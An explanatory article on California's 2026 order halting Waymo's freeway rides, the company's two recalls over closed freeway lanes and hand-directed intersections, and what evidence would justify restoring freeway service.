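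California withdrew permission for one operating domain, freeways, and left the rest of Waymo's deployment permit in place. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) quotes the company confirming that service on surface streets was continuing.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for that problem on 6 November. At the end of the month, its only remedy for the closed lanes was still to keep the cars off freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety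 Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 4,488 recalled vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway closures.

#### Whether the response was early and wide enough

Waymo restricted freeway driving within about a day of the May incidents, but in the autumn it recorded eight incidents over five weeks before California acted. If the company had decided in June to end freeway rides after one more entry into a closed lane, it could have stopped them weeks earlier. Such a strict rule would sometimes halt a good service over one freak event, but after two restrictions and a recall for the same problem, another entry was strong evidence that the remedy had not worked.

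In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had failed, since most of the violations under review happened after Waymo had deployed it. An update that fixes the recorded cases can leave similar ones unfixed, so a company should have separate evidence that a remedy works.

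Barring the cars only from freeways makes sense if something about freeways causes the errors or makes them worse. Speed does make them worse, because a car that enters a work zone at 100 km/h is far more likely to kill someone than one at 30 km/h. But city streets also have cones and construction workers, and the recall over hand signals concerned intersections. If the cars have trouble recognising closures in general, they have the same weakness on the city streets where they still carry passengers, though the consequences there are less severe. Waymo's strong injury record in cities is a good reason to let that service continue, but how its cars handle closures there still needs checking.

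Waymo will need more than a few months without an incident to win back permission. If California wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures it encounters, Waymo's cars would have to encounter about 3,000 different closures, all with the same software, and enter none. Waymo can collect these encounters with specialists at the wheel. Counting closures instead of miles would keep long stretches of empty freeway from inflating the record.
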